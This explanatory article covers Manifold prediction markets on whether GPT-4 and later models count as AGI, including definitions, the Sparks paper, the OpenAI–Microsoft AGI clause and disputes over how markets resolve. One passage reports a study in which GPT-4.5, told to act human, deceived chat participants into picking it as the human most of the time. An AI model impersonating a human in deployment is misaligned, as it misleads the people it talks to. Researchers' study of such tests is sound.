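# Manifold markets on whether GPT-4 and later models count as AGI

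## What the "Sparks" paper claimed and how Manifold settles a question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with the breadth of human ability, but researchers have never agreed on a more exact definition. The disagreement became public in March 2023, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 and a team at Microsoft Research argued that the model showed "sparks" of AGI. Manifold is a website where users bet play money on questions that other users write, and AGI is a frequent subject there. A company's announcement or a test score settles some of these questions, and a judge's verdict or a vote settles others. No sizeable Manifold market appears to have asked directly whether GPT-4 is AGI. Users bet instead on whether an existing or future model would count as AGI according to particular people, tests or polls.

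### The paper and its critics

*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence: Early Experiments with GPT-4* is 155 pages long. Its lead author, Sébastien Bubeck, headed the Machine Learning Foundations group at Microsoft Research, and his team had access to GPT-4 for months while OpenAI was developing it. According to *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a New York Times report reprinted by Khaleej Times, Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, so it was hardly a neutral party.

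The team borrowed a definition of intelligence from psychology to decide what to test. It comes from *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994), a statement that Linda Gottfredson of the University of Delaware drafted for the Wall Street Journal. Fifty-two professors signed it, including Gottfredson. The statement defines intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that involves, among other things, reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience. Book learning and "test-taking smarts" are not enough. One series of Manifold markets reuses this wording as its test for AGI.

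The definition comes from a more disputed source than the title suggests. Gottfredson wrote the statement in a hurry, at the height of the dispute over *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book about IQ. Most of the statement's 25 points concern IQ tests and differences between groups, including racial ones. She invited 131 people to sign. Of the 100 who answered in time, 48 declined, though only seven said it was because the statement did not represent the mainstream. Four disputed the concept of general intelligence.

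Bubeck's team picked topics that roughly covered the abilities on the list. They used coding and mathematics to test reasoning and abstract thought, and games and software tools to test planning, problem-solving and, to a lesser extent, learning. In one puzzle, GPT-4 had to explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It proposed setting out the eggs in three rows on the book and laying the laptop on them, screen down, as a flat base for the rest.

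Bubeck described another test on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023). His young daughter loved unicorns, so he asked GPT-4 to draw one in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams with code. He reasoned that nobody would have put a TikZ unicorn online for the model to copy. The drawing was abstract but had the horn, tail and other parts in the right places. The team later deleted the code for the horn, and GPT-4 restored it when asked. GPT-4 also passed mock interviews for software engineering jobs at Amazon, Google and Meta, and on the Amazon questions it outscored every human user of the practice site.

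GPT-4's failures mostly involved planning. When the researchers asked which single digit to change in a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 to reach a different total, it guessed wrong and then defended the guess. Its accuracy on longer arithmetic improved a good deal when the prompt told it to write out each step, reaching 100% for numbers up to 40 and 90% for numbers up to 200. "Sparks" attributes the weakness to how GPT-4 produces text, one word after another, with no draft to revise. GPT-4 also could not learn from experience. Every session started from nothing, so a user who had taught it to work with new software had to explain it again the next day.

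"Sparks" concluded that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. The paper's definition of AGI, quoted in Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023), requires broad abilities "at or above human-level", including planning and learning from experience, which the team found to be GPT-4's weakest. By that definition GPT-4 was not AGI, and the paper did not say that it was. When the podcast's host distinguished "lowercase" AGI from the capitalized kind, Bubeck accepted the lowercase label for GPT-4 and said that, in his view, it would qualify for the capitalized one if it had memory and the ability to learn.

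Critics objected to the paper's method and claims. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told the New York Times that big companies were using research papers for publicity, and he noted that the authors themselves called their approach subjective and informal. In Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023), the computer scientist Talia Ringer acknowledged "some interesting phenomena" in the paper but objected to the "over-the-top claims" that followed. The most damaging objection came from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who said that because OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the training data, outsiders couldn't tell whether GPT-4's answers came from reasoning or were already in that data. He also thought the phrase about an early, incomplete AGI was too vague to be wrong, since one could say the same of a calculator or Siri. Outsiders couldn't rerun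 the tests either, because the team had used an early version of GPT-4 that Microsoft described as more powerful than the public one.

Because the training data was secret, Bubeck said in the podcast, GPT-4 may have read every published test, so its scores on those tests mean little. It even knew a code that Google had hidden in its BIG-bench test suite to guard against such leaks. He thought it was better to ask for things that nobody had asked for before. That is a fair defense of the unicorn, but a weaker one of the paper's rhyming proof that there are infinitely many primes, because the proof itself is in many textbooks. Examples that the researchers chose and judged themselves can show that GPT-4 is able to do something, but not how reliably it does it.

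The argument was still going two years later. Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) describes a debate between Bubeck, by then at OpenAI, and the linguist Emily Bender. Bender and her coauthors had coined "stochastic parrot" for models that, in their view, string words together without understanding. She held that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence and that the data behind it must be open. Bubeck still maintained that only probing a system can reveal understanding and that no benchmark can, but he now allowed that the truth was "both parrot and spark".

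### Two definitions, two verdicts

Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that the two sides of the "Sparks" dispute largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed on whether it counted as general intelligence. This is slightly oversimplified, since Marcus did doubt what lay behind the outputs. But Aguilera Briones is right that they disagreed about the label, and the reason is clearest when the psychologists' definition is compared with a second one.

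OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The sentence was still on the company's website in August 2026, although heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that newer principles from chief executive Sam Altman put less weight on AGI. Under the charter's definition, a system must do most paid work better than humans and act largely on its own. The 1994 definition contains none of these conditions. It lists mental abilities without setting a required level, and a person who has never held a job can have all of them.

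GPT-4 clearly fails OpenAI's definition, but whether it meets the psychologists' 1994 definition depends on how much of each listed ability one requires. Passing job interviews is decent evidence that GPT-4 can reason and solve problems, two abilities on the 1994 list. But Bubeck himself warned against concluding that Amazon could hire GPT-4, because the interviews were designed for people, who can be assumed to remember today's work tomorrow. A programmer without that ability would be of limited use to an employer, and the standard in OpenAI's charter covers most other occupations as well.

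Some readers set a low bar for AGI and said GPT-4 met it. The software designer Andy Matuschak called it "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" because it did at least as well as a typical well-educated teenager on almost any short intellectual task. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a much higher bar. It defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it splits human cognition into ten areas worth 10 points each. GPT-4 scores 27 out of 100, including 8 points for general knowledge and 6 for reading and writing. It gets none for storing long-term memories and none for on-the-spot reasoning, an ability for which Bubeck's team had praised it. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that they measure human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, the kind in OpenAI's charter. Marcus is one of the paper's 33 authors.

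More testing will not close such gaps. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, because the word, like "health", both describes something and expresses approval of it. Whoever defines AGI therefore also decides which abilities matter. OpenAI's wording, for instance, implies that work without a market price matters less.

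### Prices, payouts and who decides

Manifold, a betting site, still needs an answer so that it can pay the winners. Users bet in mana (Ṁ), a play currency they cannot turn into cash. According to Manifold's April 2026 FAQ, new users receive Ṁ1,000 free and can buy more. On a yes/no market, users trade YES and NO shares. When the market resolves, meaning that someone declares the outcome, each winning share pays Ṁ1 and each losing share pays nothing.

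The percentage a market shows is its price, so at 57% a YES share costs about Ṁ0.57. A trader who thinks YES is more likely than that can expect to gain by buying it. Buying YES raises the price, and buying NO lowers it. The site fills each order first from other users' standing offers, then from an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price. The market maker trades from a pool of mana funded by the fee for creating the market. When that pool is small, one large bet can move the price a lot.

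A trader who buys 100 YES shares at 57% spends Ṁ57, if we ignore the slight price rise that the purchase causes. The trader can hold the shares until the market resolves or sell them for Ṁ70 if the price rises to 70%.

| Resolution | Shares held to the end | Shares sold earlier for Ṁ70 |
|---|---|---|
| YES | Ṁ100 paid out, a gain of Ṁ43 | the gain of Ṁ13 stands |
| NO | nothing paid out, a loss of Ṁ57 | the gain of Ṁ13 stands |
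| N/A | Ṁ57 returned, no gain or loss | Manifold takes back the Ṁ13 |

Resolving a question N/A cancels the market. Manifold refunds the stakes and reclaims profits from earlier sales, even if this leaves a trader with a negative balance. Since N/A brings neither gain nor loss, the buyer in the example breaks even when 43*y* = 57*n*, or *y*/(*y* + *n*) = 0.57, where *y* is the chance of YES and *n* is the chance of NO. A price of 57% is therefore an estimate of how likely YES is if the market isn't cancelled, and it doesn't indicate how likely cancellation is.

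The user who wrote the question, the creator, normally resolves it, and the FAQ allows creators to use their own judgment. One of its sample questions is whether the creator will enjoy the Metaverse. A creator who thinks the truth lies between yes and no may resolve to a percentage. When James, one of the three founders, introduced the site on the Effective Altruism Forum, he listed the creator's power to decide among Manifold's differences from older prediction markets, which insisted on objective criteria. Under Manifold's *Guidance for running a market*, creators should clarify vague criteria and not exploit technicalities on their own markets. Moderators, who are users with special powers on the site, can overturn a resolution in exceptional cases, and only they and the staff can resolve a market N/A.

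Metaculus, another forecasting site, has moderators review each question before publication. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* said that many Metaculus questions still end ambiguously because it is hard to say exactly what one means about the future.

Manifold also hosts polls, where people give their opinion on whether a model is AGI without betting. Traders on a market forecast how the question will resolve, so someone who is sure that a model is not AGI still has good reason to buy YES if the market's creator seems likely to decide that it is.

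This hardly mattered for most questions about GPT-4. A Manifold employee reviewed several of them just after the launch in *How well did Manifold predict GPT-4?*. Traders bet on the release date, and the price jumped on March 9, 2023, when a Microsoft executive in Germany mentioned that the model was about to appear. They also grew more confident that GPT-4 would solve the "Monty Fall" problem, a variant of a well-known probability puzzle, but it failed. Anyone could check both outcomes. Another market concerned sentience, a term at least as vague as AGI. Its creator, the social scientist Jacy Reese Anthis, made it a question about an event by asking whether credible experts would claim that GPT-4 was sentient. The price soon after opening was 16%.

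When a market asks whether a model is AGI without such a substitute, someone has to decide whether the term applies. A trader could know everything the model can do and still lose by misjudging which definition the creator has in mind. The price combines a forecast about machines with a forecast about how one person will use a word, and the percentage alone does not show how much each contributes.

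## Questions settled by a company's statement or a test score

A market's creator can avoid the argument over what AGI means by asking whether a model's maker calls it AGI. The user WilliamGunn did this in Manifold's *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?*. The market would resolve YES if, on release, OpenAI stated that GPT-5 had achieved AGI, whether in a press release, a blog post or a remark by a key executive. The description also defined AGI as a system that can understand, learn and apply knowledge across a wide range of tasks at least as well as humans, but OpenAI's statement would count whatever definition the company used.

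In July 2025 a Manifold market put the chance that OpenAI would claim GPT-5 was AGI at 9%. OpenAI made no such claim, and the market resolved NO on August 8, 2025. Only 16 people traded on it, and the most successful made Ṁ15, so the 9% is weak evidence of what informed people expected. A similar Metaculus question, which gave OpenAI 30 days after the release to make the claim, attracted 121 forecasters and also resolved No. Manifold appears to have had no equivalent market on GPT-4, GPT-4.5 or o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced in December 2024.

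A second market about GPT-5 took its answer from another market's price. *Will GPT-5 make Manifold think very near-term AGI is more likely?* would resolve YES if Manifold's odds of an AI passing an adversarial Turing test by the end of 2029 were higher a month after GPT-5's release than before it. In such a test, informed judges hold long text interviews and try to tell an AI from human participants. In May 2026, long after the odds could have been compared, Manifold still listed the question as open, at 11% with 46 traders. The low price suggests that GPT-5 had not made traders more optimistic, but this is very little evidence about whether GPT-5 was AGI.

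WilliamGunn's design is attractive mainly because anyone can check whether OpenAI has made a statement. But a company may have commercial or legal reasons to call a model AGI, or to avoid the term, regardless of what the model can do.

### Claims and hints

Other markets asked whether OpenAI would claim AGI for any model. Manifold's *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?* came from a "low-confidence prediction" on the technology podcast *Hard Fork*. A claim by a top executive such as Sam Altman would have been enough for a YES. A single bet of Ṁ500 on NO cut the probability from 23% to 15%, so the pool of mana behind the market must have been small. Forecasters on Metaculus were far more doubtful by November 2025, when a question by RyanBeck (2024), *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?*, stood at 1% with 371 forecasters.

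A company might also believe that it had AGI and not say so. The largest market of this kind, Manifold's *Will OpenAI hint at or claim to have AGI by 2025 end?*, was meant to allow for this. It would resolve YES if OpenAI either publicly claimed to have AGI or gave a "hint", meaning an action that OpenAI had reserved for when it achieved AGI. The market's creator, a user called firstuserhere, adopted the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter and would have switched to a new one if OpenAI's board had changed it. By July 2025 the market had about 1,800 traders and a trading volume of roughly Ṁ1 million.

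The example of a hint came from OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Microsoft had a license to OpenAI's pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI's board would decide when a system counted as AGI and so fell outside the license. If OpenAI withheld a model from Microsoft on these grounds while the partnership otherwise continued, outsiders could infer that the board had privately declared the model AGI. The market's creator promised not to trade in it, because judging a hint would be subjective.

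Traders soon questioned the wording. One sold Ṁ919 of NO because withholding a piece of intellectual property seemed far from proof of even a weak claim to AGI. The creator answered that an exclusion would count only if OpenAI made it because the system was AGI, and that the criteria would change if OpenAI began to exclude technology for other reasons. The trader accepted this and went back to betting NO.

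A harder problem was that OpenAI's executives might invoke the clause simply to get out of the contract. One trader complained that the market could then resolve YES even if everyone agreed that OpenAI had not achieved AGI. OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that the company would declare it too early, using a high-performing model as the milestone (Fortune, 2025).

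By November 2024 the creator had deleted their account, so moderators would have to decide the outcome. A trader called Primer pointed out that everyone was now betting on how some moderator would interpret what the creator had meant. Another user, jack, read the rules to mean that a literal claim to AGI would count as YES, while enormous profits without any use of the AGI clause would count as NO.

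The market's price was 30% in November 2024 and 24% in December. Late that month, OpenAI presented o3 and its score on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to measure progress toward AGI. One trader thought this might count as a hint and bet thousands of mana on YES. Others objected that in this market a hint had to involve the charter or the Microsoft contract, and by January the title included the words "read description". The price was 33% that month, after Altman wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI". It fell to 22% in February and 19% in July.

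These prices are much higher than the 1% on Metaculus. Part of the difference comes from timing, since a claim becomes less likely as the deadline approaches. The word "hint" probably accounts for some of the rest. A trader who expected OpenAI to claim nothing could still buy YES, hoping a moderator would read the word loosely.

### The end of the AGI clause

The contract changed while the market was open. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), follows it from 2019, when OpenAI first offered Microsoft its "pre-AGI technologies". In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement between the companies, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. A system could meet the charter's definition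 without passing this financial test, and products that nobody would call AGI could pass it.

OpenAI and Microsoft signed a new agreement in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and that Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and cover models built after AGI. With two months left in the market, this removed the hint that the market's creator had described, because OpenAI could no longer keep a model from Microsoft by declaring it AGI. OpenAI still had a financial reason to declare AGI, because its revenue-sharing with Microsoft would end once the panel agreed.

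It is unclear how the moderators resolved the market, but NO seems likely. Metaculus's question *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* resolved No, so the Manifold market could have resolved YES only if a lab had hinted that it had AGI without claiming so.

In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft stated that their contractual definition of AGI had not changed. Two months later they changed the contract so that the definition mattered much less. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and that Microsoft would keep its license through 2032, though the license would no longer be exclusive. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead. If so, a future announcement by OpenAI that it has reached AGI would be somewhat better evidence than before, because OpenAI could no longer use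 it to escape the contract, although the announcement could still be publicity.

In Manifold's *Will it be public knowledge by EOY 2025...*, which did not rely on a contract, traders bet on whether evidence would emerge by the end of 2025 that a major laboratory had thought it had AGI before October 2023. The question came from a tweet that its author later deleted. OpenAI had released GPT-4 by October 2023, so proof that the company had privately considered it AGI by then should have been enough for YES. One trader bought YES partly because some people held that GPT was already AGI. The price was once above 30% but had fallen to 5% by April 2025, when the market had 159 traders.

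The sincere belief of a model's builders is better evidence than a press release, though they can be wrong too. It is also much harder to observe, so without a leak or an admission, the market would resolve NO even if a laboratory's leaders believed their model was AGI. Traders also asked whose belief mattered, and a reply in the comments settled on whatever amounted to the organization's official position.

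### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was AGI

For a few months in 2024, it seemed that a court might have to decide whether GPT-4 was AGI. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018, sued the company and Altman for putting profit ahead of its founding mission. He claimed in his complaint, which Siegler quotes in *It Depends What the Meaning of the Acronym 'AGI' Is*, that "GPT-4 is an A.G.I. algorithm" and therefore fell outside Microsoft's license. On this argument, OpenAI had no right to license GPT-4 to Microsoft and had to make the research more freely available.

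Musk cited the "Sparks" paper, written by Microsoft's own researchers, as evidence. But "Sparks" called GPT-4 an early and incomplete version of AGI, a weaker claim than his. He also argued that OpenAI's board had every reason to delay declaring AGI, because Microsoft would then lose its license and OpenAI would have to change how it made money. Microsoft feared that OpenAI would declare AGI too soon, while Musk expected it never to do so. Either way, the timing of a declaration would depend on money as well as on what the model could do.

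Siegler noted that a jury might in effect have to define AGI, but Manifold's *What will be the outcome of the Elon Musk vs. OpenAI lawsuit?* did not require a definition. Its six outcomes covered withdrawal, dismissal, and a settlement or verdict for either side. A verdict for Musk on any of his claims would have counted as a win for him, even if the court had rejected what he said about GPT-4. One trader argued that the court would probably dismiss the case because California law does not allow donors to sue a charity. Musk withdrew the suit the day before a judge was due to rule on dismissal. The market, which had 176 traders, resolved to "Dropped by Elon Musk" on June 11, 2024.

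Musk sued again, and the new case went to trial in Oakland in 2026. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the jury deliberated for two hours on May 18 and found that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The judge agreed and dismissed his claims. Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether GPT-4 was AGI.

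Even a ruling on the merits might not have settled whether GPT-4 fell outside Microsoft's license, because by 2026 that was no longer the legal question before the court. The trial concerned an alleged breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and the judge assured jurors that "this isn't a technical case", according to The Information. She also barred both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI. A court's decision is about as clear and authoritative as a resolution can be, but courts decide only the legal question before them.

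### A score out of 100

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Huang's post would have resolved a market YES if the market accepted any technology executive's word, but not if it used WilliamGunn's wording, because Huang does not run OpenAI.

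The definition that Marcus helped write in 2025 replaces such statements with a score. Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten areas of ability from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. Each area is worth 10 points, which are divided among narrower abilities. General knowledge, for example, has 2 points each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture. Testers give a model tasks adapted from human intelligence tests and add up its points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

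| Area (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's gains are largest in reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Both GPT-4 and GPT-5 score zero in storing long-term memories, which is roughly the ability Bubeck had said GPT-4 would need before he would call it AGI in the full sense.

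*By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* is a Manifold market on when a model that scores above 95% will be available to customers. Its description puts GPT-5 at 58%, one point higher than the paper does, but both scores are far below the threshold. Each of the ten areas is worth 10 points, so a model that scores zero in any one of them cannot pass. Even with full marks in the other nine, a model would need more than 5 of the 10 points for storing memories.

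In December 2025 the market had 11 traders and showed these prices:

| Released before the start of | Price |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 12% |
| 2028 | 19% |
| 2029 | 30% |
| 2030 | 44% |
| 2032 | 60% |
| 2035 | 70% |

The creator confirmed that "by" a year meant before that year began, so a model released in July 2027 would count for 2028 but not for 2027. Together, the prices imply that the probability reaches 50% some time in 2030 or 2031, although 11 people are too few for much confidence in that estimate.

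A test score is more relevant to the dispute over AGI than a company's announcement because it depends on what a model can do, and it also shows where the model falls short. But choosing the abilities and their weights is a matter of judgment. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the areas equally to reward breadth, so speed on simple tasks counts for as much as reasoning. They left out physical skills and warn that the score does not directly predict automation. A model could therefore pass and still fall short of the standard in OpenAI's charter.

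The definition comes with no automatic test, so people have to assess each model by hand. A score counts only if it comes from the paper's authors, or from a third party whose method is credibly comparable, and appears within six months of the model's release. In August 2026 the definition's website, where Hendrycks and colleagues present their results, still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. A newer model could deserve more than 95% and fail to count because nobody had scored it in time, so bettors have to predict whether testers will meet the deadline as well as how AI will progress.

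A companion market, Manifold's *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?*, included an announcement of AGI by OpenAI among the possible events. In December 2025 its seven traders gave a 24% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI, in the sense that mattered for its agreement with Microsoft, before the release of a model scoring above 95%. If Willison is right about the amendment of April 2026, no definition of AGI matters to the agreement any more, so OpenAI could now announce AGI without meeting the market's condition.

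## Questions settled by a judge, and the disputes over them

On other Manifold markets, a person judges whether AI has reached AGI, so traders need to know what standard the judge will apply, and they argue about it at length.

### Weak AGI by the end of 2025

A user called vicli created Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* with a lower bar for AGI, taken from a question on Metaculus. Forecasters there expected at the time that an AI would clear the bar around October 18, 2025. The Metaculus question, which Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces in full, requires a system to do four things that a typical college-educated person could do easily:

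- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for a chatbot that judges cannot tell from a person
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests common sense by asking what an ambiguous pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the math section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
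- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

One system has to do all four tasks. It must be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or report its progress during the game, so a developer cannot just bundle four specialized programs. Either a demonstration or a credible statement by the developers is enough. If people disagree about a system, the question's author picks two AI experts, and the three of them decide by majority vote.

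vicli linked to these tests but replaced the panel of three. The Manifold market would resolve YES if weak AGI had been achieved and this was "agreed upon by industry experts". The description did not name the experts or explain how anyone would find out what they thought. When a trader asked for details, vicli promised to resolve YES only if vicli personally believed that a system was weak AGI and a majority of industry experts concurred. vicli admitted that this majority was a vague measure, and basically expected weak AGI to arrive in time, but bet NO anyway because the experts probably wouldn't recognize it.

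The trader then asked what would happen if experts agreed on weak AGI but the system definitely could not solve *Montezuma's Revenge*. By March 2025 vicli had not replied. Another trader concluded that expert opinion would override the Metaculus tests, but someone later bet on a different reading of the criteria, putting Ṁ500 on NO because of the game and the requirement for a unified system.

Several traders disliked the reliance on experts. One compared it to asking a car salesman how good the car is, because people in the industry gain from overstating what their products can do, and wanted a scientific test such as a Turing test instead. Another replied that the Turing test has many versions and that ChatGPT had already passed some of them. A fixed test could also fail a model that had the required ability on a technicality. One trader guessed that every current language model had SAT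 questions in its training data and that no developer would remove them to satisfy Metaculus.

One trader asked, "Don't we already have it?" and suggested connecting ChatGPT to a robot. A language researcher answered that the model would not understand why the robot had failed at a task, so it would learn little from reflecting on its mistakes.

In March 2025 the market had 268 traders and a price of 29%. Traders who had read the comments knew that vicli expected to consider some system weak AGI, so at least for them, the price was largely an estimate of what a majority of experts would say.

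vicli planned to resolve the market on January 1, 2026. It is unclear what the decision was, but NO seems likely. The Metaculus question was still open in mid-2026, when Metaculus showed a median forecast of September 3, 2027. That alone does not prove that no system could pass, since perhaps nobody had run the tests under the required conditions. But experts do not seem to have agreed either. In February 2026 Nature published an article arguing that AI already had human-level intelligence, which a trader linked in the comments on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?*. The article would hardly have been needed if most experts had accepted the point a month earlier.

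### RemNi's 25 questions

The "before 2027" market is one of a series by the user RemNi, who asked whether AGI would arrive before each year from 2024 to 2048. The earliest question also appears on the site as "Did AGI emerge in 2023". OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, so this question is the closest in the series to whether GPT-4 was AGI.

All 25 questions have the same description. It defines AGI as a system that can in theory perform any intellectual task a human can. It also lists abilities, including "learn quickly, and learn from experience", that match the 1994 statement used in the "Sparks" paper almost word for word. A developer must have created the system and publicly announced it before the year in the title begins. The description doesn't set a required level for any ability or name a test.

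RemNi knew that this was incomplete. When a trader asked how RemNi would track progress and recommended someone else's countdown to AGI, RemNi objected that it required a physical body, but admitted to not having found clear criteria yet. RemNi, who was betting NO at the time, planned to follow the general consensus on what AGI means and add a list of criteria later, but the list never appeared. RemNi had deleted the account by March 2025, when most of the questions still had years to run.

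That month, a moderator called dreev discussed the problem in the comments on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*. He wanted RemNi's markets to copy the outcome of another market, because traders needed someone who could answer questions about the rules. He disclosed that he was betting heavily on NO in RemNi's markets. Traders proposed or defended four ways of settling the series.

#### An adversarial Turing test

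dreev's candidate was Manifold's *AGI When?*, which supplies the date for the large countdown clock on the site's AI page and has about 1,100 traders. It resolves to the year in which an AI exists that could pass a high-quality adversarial Turing test. For possible rules it points to a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor and to a Metaculus question by Matthew Barnett. Barnett's version is very demanding: the judges are experts in AI, the human participants have PhD-level knowledge of a scientific or technical field, and each interview lasts at least two hours.

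dreev thought it unlikely that anything less than a true AGI could get through such an interview. The rule was also the best-known one on the site. But a trader called MalachiteEagle argued that the judges' expertise would make the test worse. They would ask trick questions aimed at the known weaknesses of language models, and many humans would fail those too. Others pointed out that AI companies train their models not to deceive people, so an AI might reach human level a year or two before any company built one willing to pass as human.

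dreev had an answer to the problem of honesty. The human participants could pretend to be AI versions of themselves, so that asking "are you human?" would reveal nothing. A trader called Primer replied that nobody would ever hold such a test. This is a serious difficulty for a betting site. *AGI When?* asks whether an AI is capable of passing, and if nobody runs the test, someone has to guess the result. The market would then depend on a judge's opinion again.

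In early April 2025 traders discussed a new study in which participants chatted with a person and an AI, then had to pick the human. They picked GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to act human, 73% of the time. One trader called this strong evidence that AI could pass the full test already or would do so very soon. Another, who had tried the test online, thought the participants were not very astute, since random guessing would have been right half the time. The study's chats lasted five minutes and its judges were not experts, so it does not show that GPT-4.5 could pass as human for two hours against specialists, as dreev's proposal required.

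He had earlier suggested copying Metaculus's main AGI question, which combines a Turing test of this kind with assembling a model car and high scores on two benchmarks. A trader objected that it left out long-term autonomy. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, seven traders gave a 76% chance in April 2026 that the creator would find it absurd to call the system that passes Metaculus's tests AGI. Seven traders are too few to show much about wider opinion, but the creator set up the market on the assumption that a machine could pass every listed test and still not be AGI.

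#### A drop-in remote worker

dreev himself believed that people really mean something closer to a drop-in remote worker, an idea of the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, quotes Aschenbrenner's description of an agent that joins a company like a new employee, messages colleagues on Slack and can work independently on a big project for the equivalent of weeks. dreev's version leaves out physical tasks. If an AI can join video calls, write code and do everything else on a computer at least as well as a human, it is AGI.

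The advantage over a Turing test is that the AI has to plan and finish long projects and does not have to impersonate anyone. Several traders supported the idea. The main opponent, Dulaman, said that an AI could replace a programmer on an existing code base without being able to learn quickly, so the standard was weaker than RemNi's. DavidHiggs answered that an AI able to do 90% or 99% of remote jobs would very likely need to keep learning. Dulaman accepted a percentage of jobs as a better measure, but worried that it would depend on how fast companies adopted AI. The two agreed that the market could instead measure the share of work AI was able to do, whether or not anyone used it for that, although this would be harder to judge.

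#### RemNi's own words

Some traders saw no reason to adopt criteria from elsewhere. One asked why the criteria should change just because their author had left. MalachiteEagle thought RemNi's three sentences were better than three pages on Metaculus because they included "learn quickly, and learn from experience". MalachiteEagle argued that no model on the market in March 2025 could do this in a way that remotely resembled human memory. Bubeck had made a similar point about GPT-4 two years earlier.

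Primer agreed about the models but disagreed about the wording. A strict judge could require an AI to keep retraining itself, while a lenient one might accept extensive notes, like those Anthropic's Claude was then keeping while playing *Pokémon*. dreev thought the description was clear only in that AI obviously hadn't met it yet.

The question of whether notes count as learning came up again in 2026, when an account run by three copies of Claude Opus 4.6 commented on the "before 2027" market. According to the post, they traded on Manifold and coordinated through shared files, but lost their working memory whenever their context window filled up and had to rebuild it from notes. They gave this lack of persistent learning as a reason they were not AGI. A judge who accepted notes as learning might disagree.

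#### Cancel everything

Resolving all the questions N/A would have spared the moderators from choosing a definition, and people could have started again with clearer questions. Primer, who held no position, leaned toward this option, partly because moderators with bets were helping to write the rules and partly because traders were already betting on which rule would win. One comment advertised an "arbitrage opportunity", a chance to profit from price differences, between RemNi's market and one that dreev had just created.

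The best argument against resolving N/A was that Manifold would take back profits that traders had earned years before. One trader warned that this would make the site worse for anyone who bets on long-term questions, and dreev agreed. An N/A resolution would also have canceled a "before 2026" market that almost everyone in the thread expected to resolve NO, whatever the precise definition.

### The moderators' decision

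By the fall of 2025 dreev had summarized the arguments, and in November Manifold showed his summary among the comments on the "before 2026" market. He expected the remote-worker standard to be harder for an AI to meet than the Turing test, which would favor his own NO bets. He joked that he was inclined to choose the Turing test to avoid accusations of bias, but he believed most traders would dislike that choice. He also wrongly reported that everyone agreed passing a long adversarial Turing test was at least necessary for YES. A trader had told him in March that the test was useless and that many humans would fail it.

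On November 2, 2025, a moderator called Stralor added a rule to the series. The rule, which appears on both the "before 2027" market and Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?*, makes Manifold's *In what specific year will we hit AGI?* the baseline for the questions. If that market resolves NO for a given year and every earlier one, RemNi's question for the same period also resolves NO. If the baseline resolves YES, the moderators "dig into the nitty gritty", and RemNi's question can still resolve NO. Stralor cited a comment on the "before 2026" market, possibly dreev's summary, as guidance on what might justify YES.

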